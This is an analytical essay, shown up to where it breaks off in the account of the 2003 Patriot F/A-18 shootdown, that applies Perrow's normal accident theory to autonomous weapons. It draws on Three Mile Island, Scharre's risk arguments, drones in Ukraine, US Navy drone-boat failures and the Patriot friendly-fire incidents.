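# Are autonomous weapons normal-accident systems, and how should they be regulated?

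## Normal accidents and autonomous weapons: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly as a legal and moral problem. They have asked who is responsible for a killing that no person decided on, and whether a machine should make that decision at all. Another worry is safety, because an autonomous weapon might attack people its operators never meant to attack. Engineers and military planners disagree about how far good design and testing can prevent this.

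Much of the argument goes back to the American sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged 1999), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people build and run them. His cases were mostly civilian, such as nuclear plants, chemical works, ships, aircraft and dams.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow started from a premise that hardly anyone disputes, that everything fails sometimes. Designs have flaws, equipment breaks, procedures leave gaps, and operators make mistakes. Engineers know this and add backups, alarms and barriers, so a single failure rarely hurts anyone. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia entry, Perrow argued that the danger comes when two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that no designer or trainer had thought of, and the combination gets past the safeguards.

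Two properties of a system make this likely and dangerous. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts can affect each other in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. It grows when unrelated equipment sits close together, when one component serves several functions, and when operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines, and the crew had no way to see that there was one.

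Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, which are steps in a known sequence or at least effects that anyone can foresee. Linear interactions predominate in every system, even a nuclear plant, and the difference between systems is one of degree. Complexity in this sense is not the same as sophistication, and Perrow counted the manufacture of F-16 fighters as linear and a university as complex.

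A system is tightly coupled when a failure spreads through it quickly, with little time or slack to stop it. Operators cannot pause a chemical reaction, for example, while they decide what to do. Its steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the product, and the only substitutes available are those the designers provided in advance. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or it can be postponed for a week.

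Perrow plotted the two properties on a chart, with interactions running from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Dams, power grids and railways are in the upper left. A failing dam, for example, is easy to understand but very hard to stop. Assembly lines and the post office are in the lower left, where faults are easy to see and to recover from. Universities and research firms are in the lower right, where surprises are common but there is time to deal with them. The upper right, where Perrow expected normal accidents, contains nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning.

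Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement rather than measurement, and he acknowledged that their positions can change. Air traffic control was once more tightly coupled than it is now, but separation rules and narrow routes gave controllers more room to recover from mistakes. A technology's position depends partly on how people build it and the rules under which they use it, which will matter a good deal for weapons.

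### Two kinds of accident

A normal accident, also called a system accident, is caused by several failures interacting in ways that nobody foresaw and that even properly trained people could not have made sense of at the time. A component-failure accident also begins with one or more parts failing, but the consequences follow in an expected sequence that trained people could have understood as it happened.

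Component-failure accidents are far more common than system accidents. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a detailed summary of the 1984 edition, reports Perrow's estimate that about a tenth of the roughly 3,000 event reports a year in American nuclear power described accidents, and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, nearly all of them minor. Perrow did not count the best-known disasters of the 1980s as system accidents. He attributed the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to large and avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Later writers have been less strict. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, applies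 Perrow's theory to weapons and cites Chernobyl and the shuttle losses as evidence. Those cases show that hazardous systems can fail catastrophically, but they are poor evidence that the failures were unpreventable.

The distinction has practical weight because the remedies differ. Better parts, better training and honest management will prevent most component-failure accidents. Against normal accidents they help less, and an added safety device can make matters worse by giving the system one more thing that can go wrong. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a piece of zirconium sheet that a safety committee had insisted on adding tore loose, blocked the flow of coolant and let part of the fuel melt. (Perrow classed even this as a component-failure accident.)

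### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of a single accident, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor had two loops of water. High-pressure water in the primary loop carried heat away from the core. Water in the secondary loop absorbed that heat and turned to steam, which drove the turbine. If the secondary loop stopped absorbing heat, the primary loop would overheat.

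In Perrow's reconstruction, the accident began when perhaps a cup of water leaked past a seal in the equipment that purifies the secondary water. The leak probably set off a false signal, which stopped the secondary pumps, and the turbine shut down. Emergency pumps started up as designed, but two closed valves blocked their flow. Maintenance workers had apparently shut the valves two days earlier and never reopened them. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a repair tag hung over one and nobody noticed the other.

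With nowhere for the heat to go, pressure rose in the primary loop. A relief valve opened to reduce it, and control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, though radioactive decay went on producing heat. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept pouring out. The valve's indicator on the panel read "closed" because it registered only that the signal to close had been sent. All four failures (the lost pumps, the shut valves, the stuck valve and the false indicator) were in place within 13 seconds.

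For the next two hours, the operators misunderstood what was happening in the plant. No gauge showed the level of water in the core, so they watched the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the primary loop. It was rising. They had been trained to avoid filling that tank completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were forcing water into the reactor. The level was rising because steam forming in the core was pushing water up into the tank, leaving the fuel uncovered. Someone found the two closed valves after eight minutes, but the relief valve stayed open for about two hours and 20 minutes, until the crew, apparently prompted by a newcomer to the control room, shut a second valve behind it. By then a third of the coolant had gone. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held.

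The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) put most of the blame on the operators. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow objected that they had acted on what the instruments showed, and that cutting back the pumps became an "error" only once people knew what had been happening. He also reported that eighteen months before the accident, the same type of valve had stuck open at a plant near Toledo, Ohio, and the operators had made the same cut in the water supply, luckily at low power. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer urged a warning to other plants, but their memo got lost in the company. This is awkward for Perrow's argument, because it means part of the accident had been foreseeable. He replied that the industry produced thousands of warnings, and that people could pick out the one that mattered only in hindsight. His reply is stronger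 because even the instructions that the manufacturer sent out after the accident did not settle the matter. They proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the manufacturer had to change them again.

Perrow also argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex need to be run in two conflicting ways. Tight coupling requires central control and prompt obedience to the manual, since there is no time for debate. But the people on the spot also need discretion, because in a complex system only they have a chance of working out what is going on. Perrow found no way for an organisation to have both at once.

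### What "inevitable" means

Perrow called such accidents inevitable, meaning that in a complex and tightly coupled system their probability never falls to zero, so one will happen over a long enough run. He wrote that "normal" expresses a characteristic of the system and is "not a statement of frequency", adding: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He granted that such accidents seldom happen.

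Let p be the probability of a serious normal accident in one year of one plant's operation, and suppose that the years are independent. The chance of at least one accident in n plant-years is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. If p is one in 10,000, a hundred plants running for a hundred years have a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident, while one plant running for ten years has a chance of about one in a thousand. A serious accident can therefore be practically inevitable across an industry over time but very unlikely at any one plant. The conclusion that an accident is inevitable also assumes that p stays above some floor. If engineers kept reducing p fast enough as plant-years accumulated, the chance of an accident would never approach certainty.

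Perrow's theory gives no value for p, and estimating one from experience takes a long time. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 with reactors of that size. Such a short accident-free record is compatible with very different accident rates. It also cannot refute a claim about the long run, which is why *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* treats the theory as hard to test.

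### Perrow's policy test

Perrow weighed each technology's catastrophic potential against the cost of the alternatives, and he did not want to shut down everything in the dangerous corner of his chart. He considered who the victims would be as well as how many, since operators and passengers accept some of the risk, while bystanders do not and future generations cannot. According to the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s 1985 review of *Normal Accidents*, he rated nuclear power, nuclear weapons and accidents with engineered DNA as the worst because they might kill thousands or millions, and placed chemical plants and dangerous cargoes at sea some way behind because they would normally kill hundreds.

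The test sorts technologies into three groups. Perrow would abandon those that could do enormous harm and that society could manage without, among which he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict those that carry a grave risk but are hard to give up or promise large benefits, such as marine transport and genetic engineering. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and airliners. He assessed costs much more roughly than harms. In 1981 he argued that the United States could do without its nuclear plants because they made about 12 per cent of its electricity while more than twice that capacity stood idle elsewhere. The Columbia reviewer called his economics vague and superficial, a criticism that is partly fair.

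Chemical and nuclear plants are in the same corner of the chart, but Perrow would keep chemical plants and close nuclear ones. Being prone to normal accidents is therefore not enough reason to ban a technology. Regulators must also judge how much harm one accident could do and what would be lost without the technology. Short of a ban, Perrow suggested making operations smaller, loosening the coupling, moving the hazard away from people and making owners pay for the accidents they cause.

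### From power plants to weapons

Perrow listed "weapon systems" among the technologies the theory applies to, but did not say which ones. His closest military example is a false alarm at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A faulty 46-cent chip changed a zero to a two in a routine test message. Because the message had the same format as a real warning, command posts received word of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The warning went to officers who could check it against an independent source, the satellites and radars, before any weapon was used. They found nothing and called off the alert. When the alarm recurred three days later, they needed less than three minutes to do so.

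Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguished three degrees of autonomy by how far a human can still intervene. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine waits for a human to approve each attack. In supervised operation, it attacks without waiting, but a human can stop attacks under way. In fully autonomous operation, no human can intervene in time. Military writers describe these as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The labels describe only what a person is able to do, and someone who can intervene may fail to do so. The crew at Three Mile Island could have closed the valve at any moment, but left it open for more than two hours.

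Definitions of autonomous weapons vary, and states had not agreed on one when UNIDIR wrote in 2016. Most depend on whether the machine selects and attacks targets after launch. They exclude software that only proposes targets to a commander beforehand, though a fault in that software could also kill the wrong people.

An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians or the operators' own or allied forces, in which case the attack is called fratricide, or friendly fire. Unintended engagements can have different causes. If a missile hits a bus because one sensor broke, that is a component-failure accident, which a better sensor might have prevented. If it hits the bus because a working sensor, a sensible rule and an ordinary radio delay combined in a way nobody had imagined, that is a normal accident. Weapons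 can also fail because an enemy deceives or disables them, a danger that Perrow's power plants mostly did not face.

Scharre concluded that accidents with autonomous weapons are, over a long enough time, inevitable in Perrow's sense. Whether he was right depends on whether these weapons combine interactive complexity with tight coupling, or whether designers and commanders can keep them simple and slow enough to avoid that combination. If the weapons do fit the theory, governments would still have to decide whether to ban them, limit where and how forces may use them, or rely on the ordinary testing and improvement that Perrow thought sufficient for airliners.

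## Anti-radar weapons: how autonomy changes the damage from one fault

Scharre joined Perrow's claim that some systems are bound to have accidents to a claim of his own about how much harm one accident can do. He assumed for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would work well and lawfully under most conditions, so he was writing about rare failures and not about incompetent machines. Step by step, his argument runs like this:

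1. In a complex and tightly coupled system, good design, testing and training make accidents rarer but cannot rule them out.
2. Autonomous weapons that can operate in varied surroundings are complex and tightly coupled, and they face enemies who look for ways to make them fail.
3. Over a long enough period of use, some of them will therefore attack things that their operators did not mean to attack.
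4. A person who must approve each attack can stop after the first mistake. A failing autonomous weapon can go on until someone regains control of it or it runs out of ammunition.
5. Weapons of one type run the same software, so a flaw in one of them is probably a flaw in all.

He concluded that an autonomous weapon can do more damage when it fails than an equivalent weapon whose attacks a human approves, and that armed forces need a very strong military reason to accept the risk.

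Steps 1 to 3 depend on Perrow's theory, but steps 4 and 5 do not, because an ordinary programming error could also make a weapon repeatedly attack the wrong targets. Scharre allowed that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. A lower failure rate therefore answers his argument only if it outweighs the extra harm per failure. A weapon that fails a tenth as often but does twenty times the damage each time is twice as harmful on average.

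### Damage potential

Scharre measures that harm by damage potential, the damage a failing weapon could do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Damage potential rises with the size of the warhead, the speed of attack, the ammunition on board, the distance the weapon can travel, and the time people need to notice and correct the fault. The intended target also matters, because a weapon that attacks people is more dangerous to civilians than one that attacks only tanks or radars.

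Scharre gave no formula for combining these factors, but the number of wrong attacks cannot exceed the smallest of three limits: the ammunition on board, the rate of attack multiplied by the time to correction, and the number of mistaken targets within range. If a drone has eight missiles and can attack once every ten minutes, it will have made about three wrong attacks by the time its controllers stop it after half an hour. It would have made no more with eighty missiles. If its controllers cannot reach it at all, it can make eight. Losing contact is therefore most dangerous when a weapon carries a lot of ammunition and covers a large area.

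### Four weapons with one seeker

Anti-radar weapons home in on the radio waves a radar transmits, and air forces use them to knock out air defences. Scharre compared four that could carry the same seeker and targeting software. Two exist, and he invented the other two for the comparison.

| Weapon | Time aloft | Attacks per flight | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | One | To attack a particular known or likely radar |
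| Harpy loitering munition | Over 2.5 hours | One | To attack whatever radars are in an area |
| Drone with human approval (hypothetical) | Many hours | Several | To attack each target the drone reports |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | Several | To send the drone out |

He then supposed that the software began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

With the HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile), the fault causes limited damage. Nobody guides the missile after launch, but Scharre counted it as semi-autonomous because its narrow field of view and short flight confine it to the radar the crew intended to hit. It could hit a wrong object only if that object were in front of the seeker during those few minutes. The crew can also consider whether the radar is in a town, which the missile cannot do. If a missile hits the wrong thing, the crew can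 stop firing.

A Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. It searches for at least 33 times as long as a HARM is in flight, and its operators can judge only whether attacking radars in that general area is acceptable. Scharre gave the Harpy a greater damage potential for this reason, but this uses his own term loosely, because a Harpy, like a HARM, has one warhead and can hit only one wrong target. The longer search mainly raises the chance that it will find a wrong target.

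The damage from one fault grows when operators launch several Harpies, because they may be unable to recall those already in the air. Suppose a unit launches one weapon every 15 minutes and stops as soon as one hits the wrong target. If the weapons are HARMs, each comes down before the next is launched, and the fault causes one wrong attack. If they are Harpies, and the first flies for most of its two and a half hours before it strikes, nine others may be searching for targets with the same faulty software.

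The hypothetical drones differ only in who approves the attack, so they isolate the effect of human control better than the two real weapons do. The first drone reports each radar it finds to controllers, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings, and fires a HARM-like missile only if they approve. One missile may still go astray, but the controllers can then refuse further attacks. Scharre noted that this safeguard works only if the controllers have enough information to judge and do not approve as a formality. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are evidence that crews sometimes approve a machine's mistake.

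The fully autonomous drone could keep attacking the wrong objects until it ran out of missiles, possibly over thousands of miles. It could also start a war. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because the weapon does not come back. A drone can return to base, so commanders may be tempted to send it on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If it then correctly identified and destroyed an enemy radar, the attack would still be an unintended engagement, because nobody had decided to begin hostilities.

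### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Scharre's fifth step extends the fault from one weapon or a handful to every weapon of the type. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts or units at once. In his example from aviation, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line on the type's first deployment to the Pacific. No test had revealed how the software would behave at the date line, even though everyone knew the line was there.

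The effect on risk is easy to calculate. Imagine that a force sends out 1,000 single-use autonomous weapons, and that in each of them there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that makes it attack the wrong target. If the faults are independent, the probability of exactly k wrong attacks is

P(k) = C(1000, k) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k weapons out of 1,000. The expected number of wrong attacks is 1,000 × 0.001, or one. There is a 37 per cent chance of none at all, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 10 million.

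Now suppose the weapons have no individual faults but share one flaw, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that they meet the conditions that trigger it. The expected number of wrong attacks is again one, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance of no wrong attacks and a 0.1 per cent chance of 1,000.

A military that looked only at averages would rate the two fleets as equally safe, and if it went by experience instead, it would prefer the fleet with the shared flaw, which is more dangerous. After 100 such operations, the fleet with independent faults would have made about 100 wrong attacks, mostly in ones and twos, while there would be a 90 per cent chance that the fleet with the shared flaw had made none, which would leave its officers no reason to suspect a problem.

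The worst case of a thousand wrong attacks requires every weapon to be in the air, meet the trigger and find something to hit before anyone can intervene. If the trigger is a local oddity, such as an unusual farm vehicle, the first wrong attack may give enough warning to ground the rest. Crews firing a thousand HARMs with the same flaw would notice the wrong attacks and stop, unless they fired them all at once. The danger of shared software depends on how many weapons are beyond recall at the same moment, and therefore on the time to correction.

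However, the 1-in-1,000 probability understates the risk in war, because an enemy who discovers the flaw will trigger it deliberately, at the worst possible time. Scharre thought that enemies would have strong incentives to turn such weapons against the side using them, either by hacking the software or by exploiting its predictable behaviour.

One remedy is to vary the software. Suppose ten groups of 100 weapons ran ten programs with unrelated flaws, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being triggered. The expected number of wrong attacks would still be one. The chance of at least one group failing would rise to about 1 per cent, but a failure would usually cause 100 wrong attacks rather than 1,000, and it would be practically impossible for the whole fleet to fail at once. However, ten programs would have to be written, tested and maintained, and programmers working from the same specification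 may well make the same mistakes.

Scharre saw people as a natural source of this variety. They reach different conclusions in the same situation, he argued, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. He was right that people vary more than identical copies of software, but he overstated how independent they are. Operators with the same training, the same display and the same false intelligence can all make the same mistake.

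### Borrie's and Carvin's versions

UNIDIR researcher John Borrie applied normal accident theory to human control of weapons in a 2014 talk in New York. Scharre's report and UNIDIR's 2016 paper both cite the talk. Like Scharre's report, the UNIDIR paper treats accidents as inevitable, but it puts more weight on machine learning and is much more skeptical of the human operator.

In machine learning, developers train a statistical model on examples instead of writing out rules. Even the people who run such a system do not fully understand what it has learned. They can watch how it behaves in tests, but in 2016 they could not prove how it would behave elsewhere. UNIDIR's paper gives the example of a weapon that has operated where any moving vehicle is a legitimate target and then meets an ambulance or a bus full of civilians. The paper also calls machine-learning systems tightly coupled because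 many consist of a single opaque network. That stretches Perrow's term, since coupling depends on how quickly the network's output leads to an attack and whether anyone can intervene.

Scharre and UNIDIR disagree more sharply about the person in the loop. Scharre compared the operator to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. In his view, the operator loosens the coupling by pausing between attacks, so a single failure cannot lead to many. UNIDIR treats a human check as one more redundant part, which can cause accidents just as Perrow's added safety devices can. In its view, the check also encourages people to take more risks because they feel protected. Studies of aircraft automation found that it could increase pilots' mental workload while leaving them less aware of what the aircraft was doing.

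Such surprises are most likely when a machine acts without immediate instructions, its users poorly understand how it works in different situations, and it gives them little feedback. An autonomous weapon out of radio contact could easily meet all these conditions. Its commander may even prefer radio silence, because surprising the enemy can matter more than monitoring the weapon. UNIDIR warned that operators might become scapegoats for machines they could neither understand nor control.

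The two positions are more compatible than they look. Scharre claimed only that an operator would limit the number of wrong attacks after the first, while UNIDIR's evidence is mostly about people who failed to prevent or diagnose an accident. An operator who doesn't know why a weapon hit a bus can still decline to fire another. But the operator first has to find out that it hit a bus, and if that takes a day, approving each attack separately gives little protection.

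UNIDIR was also more willing than Scharre to consider a ban. Scharre wanted militaries to weigh the risk against the military value, keep humans in the loop where they could, and agree on common expectations with other states. UNIDIR included among its options a prohibition or moratorium under which anyone who wanted to introduce the weapons would have to prove them safe, though it thought the prospects were dim.

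The Canadian political scientist Stephanie Carvin also used the theory, in *Normal Autonomous Accidents* (2017). She expected some autonomous weapons to fail and asked what happens after an accident, whereas Scharre considered only safety and deliberately left out legal responsibility.

### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

This was largely speculative in 2016. Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", although he classed the Harpy as one, and UNIDIR thought that few if any were in use. Both treated neural networks, the kind of machine learning behind modern image recognition, as a problem for future weapons. Scharre cited a 2015 experiment in which networks classified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. The experiment tested the networks of its day and doesn't measure the error rate of current ones.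 The larger change since 2016 is that armies now put image recognition into cheap weapons.

In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves in to attack. She judged that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. Jamming is a strong incentive for autonomy, because a drone that needs a radio link to its pilot becomes useless when the enemy blocks the signal, often in the last stretch before the target. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's long-range autonomous weapons, describes Russian drones and missiles that can now lock on to a target and keep homing after they lose contact.

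A human chooses the target for most of these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. If the pilot picks out a truck and the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself, it resembles a HARM more than a Harpy. In Scharre's terms, a weapon that loses contact "fails safe" if it attacks only targets that a human has already approved, and "fails deadly" if it may look for new ones. A drone that finishes an attack its pilot began fails safe by this standard. The same camera and computer would work in a drone that fails deadly, so a change of software could turn one kind into the other.

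There are signs that some drones now choose their own targets. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, July 2026) describes a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, that hit a Ukrainian facility. It carried a camera and a computer but no antenna for a pilot's commands. This shows that nobody was steering it by the usual link at the end, but the drone may not have chosen what to hit, since the Russians could have loaded a picture or a location before launch. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, August 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer suited to running AI software, in the wreckage of another drone. The object-recognition code on it was unencrypted and still readable. Molfar Intelligence Institute adds that Ukrainian intelligence has reported drones and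 cruise missiles that can search for and select targets.

These reports come from one side in a war, but physical wreckage with readable code is better evidence than most. It is still weak evidence of an accident, because calling the deaths an unintended engagement would require knowing what the Russian operators meant to hit, and a drone that kills civilians may be doing what its makers wanted. The case supports Scharre's prediction that militaries would build such weapons more than it supports his prediction about how they would fail.

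The drones in Ukraine also differ from the weapon that worried him most, a large, fully autonomous drone that was dangerous because it carried many missiles. They mostly carry one warhead and do not return, so each can make only one wrong attack. The risk of mass error now depends on the number of drones in the air and the software they share. As jamming becomes less effective, defenders can try to fool the recognition software instead, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) includes dummy targets among the countermeasures it discusses. A dummy that deceives one drone will probably deceive others with the same software. Wasting warheads on dummies harms nobody, but a civilian object could also deceive the software by chance.

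### The US Navy's drone boats

The clearest recent case of a shared software failure occurred in May 2025, during US Navy tests in which nobody fired a weapon. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, when the boats rejected their inputs and idled. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post sharply critical of Anduril, reports that crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore until nine the next morning.

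This common-mode failure was fairly benign because the boats responded by stopping. But stopping is not always safe at sea, and the drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Two months later, during a test off California, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, a second boat ran into it (Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China*, 2025). *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave, riding over the first boat's foredeck and apparently continuing on its course. The boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A few weeks before, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing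 it, and rescuers had to pull the captain from the water.

An anonymous source with direct knowledge told reporters that software failures and human error had combined to cause both accidents, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

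On that account, the drone boats fit Perrow's theory better than the drones in Ukraine do. Several companies' products had to work together, the trouble was partly in the connections between them, and people also made mistakes. But the account rests largely on one unnamed person, and nobody has publicly traced the sequence of failures as Perrow did for Three Mile Island. A moving boat hitting a stationary one is also easy to foresee, and any collision-avoidance system should be able to prevent it.

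*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, instead traces several military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. In the Patriot's case, it points to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors. If the drone boats had a similar problem, better procurement could prevent many failures that would be inevitable under Scharre's argument. Both explanations can be true of the same programme, since careless development may leave a complex system with more flaws that can interact.

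Anduril says that failures are the purpose of testing. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the documented incidents, which involved several of its products, were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. Reuters could not establish how many of the Altius test flights had failed, so the flight hours don't show the failure rate. Still, the general point is fair, because when a flaw strands boats in an exercise, engineers can fix it before a war. It would count against Anduril if the same kind of failure kept happening, or if the Navy deployed the boats before anyone understood the flaw.

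### One drone or the whole fleet

A Molniya with a camera and a computer is a simple machine. The camera supplies an image, the computer identifies a target in it and steers towards it, and the warhead explodes. If the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the remaining steps still happen in the expected order, so this is a component-failure accident by Perrow's definitions. The coupling is tight, because without a radio link nobody can intervene between recognition and impact. A single drone therefore belongs near the dams on Perrow's chart, not the nuclear plants.

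When the drone's neural network misreads an image, only one component has failed, and one unreliable component does not make a system complex in Perrow's sense. UNIDIR's emphasis on hidden interactions suggests an objection, since a network may look like one part but contains a vast number of learned connections that nobody can usefully inspect, and light, weather, camouflage and passers-by all affect its output. All this makes the drone hard to predict, but a misread image is still a single failure. The difference affects the remedy, because better training images, more testing and tighter limits on where the drone may attack all directly address recognition errors.

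A fleet is not automatically a complex system either. A thousand identical drones that never communicate are not coupled, because one drone's failure does not affect the others. They may all fail together because they share a flaw, but that is the same component failure repeated a thousand times. This is still dangerous, but the calculation above measures the danger without Perrow's theory.

Normal accidents become possible when the drones and the people running them depend on each other during an operation. The drones may receive software updates from one source, take targets from a common network, and share the air or the water with machines from other suppliers. A late update, an old map and a brief loss of signal could combine in a way that no one had tested, much as the Navy's boats had trouble where one company's system connected to another's. If the drones also passed target data to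 each other, one drone's misidentification could send dozens of others to the same place within seconds. Such a fleet would be complex and tightly coupled even if every drone were as simple as a Molniya.

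## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, was already a network of this kind in 2003. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where a small crew watches a display, and several missile launchers. It takes orders from a battalion headquarters. Friendly aircraft fly in the same airspace, and their safety depends on the Army and the air forces exchanging the right codes and flight plans. During the American-led invasion of Iraq that spring, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

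The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator approves the attack. In automatic mode, a form of supervised operation, it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Scharre, one accident happened in each mode.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, when it was still 22 March in Britain, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. (Scharre's report dates the accident to 24 March.)

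The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that they instead saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, such as the HARM, coming straight at them. The battery queried the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which identifies the aircraft by radio to friendly radars, and got no answer. The crew then fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

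The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had passed a test before engine start, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. Its power supply had probably failed without setting off a cockpit warning. The airmen had procedures for flying home without IFF but didn't know they needed to use them.

The American battery's Patriot computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have been much tighter. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the air traffic. The missing equipment may also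 explain why they had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry called the battery's operation "autonomous", but meant only that the crew were working on their own.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, but the US Army psychologist Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

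Scharre described the accident as the simultaneous failure of three independent systems: the automated target identification, the IFF and the human operator. But these systems were not very independent. Patriot's computer treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the inquiry concluded that a reply would have prevented the classification. The missing reply must have looked to the crew like confirmation of the computer's classification, but that classification was already partly based on it. If each safeguard fails once in 100 occasions and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. If an IFF failure always causes the other two to fail, the rate rises to once in 100. The real figure was somewhere in between, since most aircraft with a failed IFF do not fly like missiles.

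The two governments explained the accident differently. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. On the same day, the British junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause, and named Patriot's wide criteria and weak rules of engagement alongside the IFF. The British explanation is more complete, because the failed IFF can explain why the Tornado was unidentified but not why the computer took it for a missile.

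### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any launch. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a personal history of his more than 35 years of work on the system, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

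On 2 April, Patriots were protecting an Army division near Karbala while Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like missiles. Two batteries reported the missile to headquarters, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworked news story about Central Command's findings. Because interference between radars can mislead both batteries at once, a second report is weaker confirmation than it would normally be.

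The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only standby was stopping them from firing. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two interceptors launched. According to Hawley, an interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, searched for a nonexistent missile, and found White's jet. White saw the launches and tried to evade, but the interceptors reached him in less than ten seconds.

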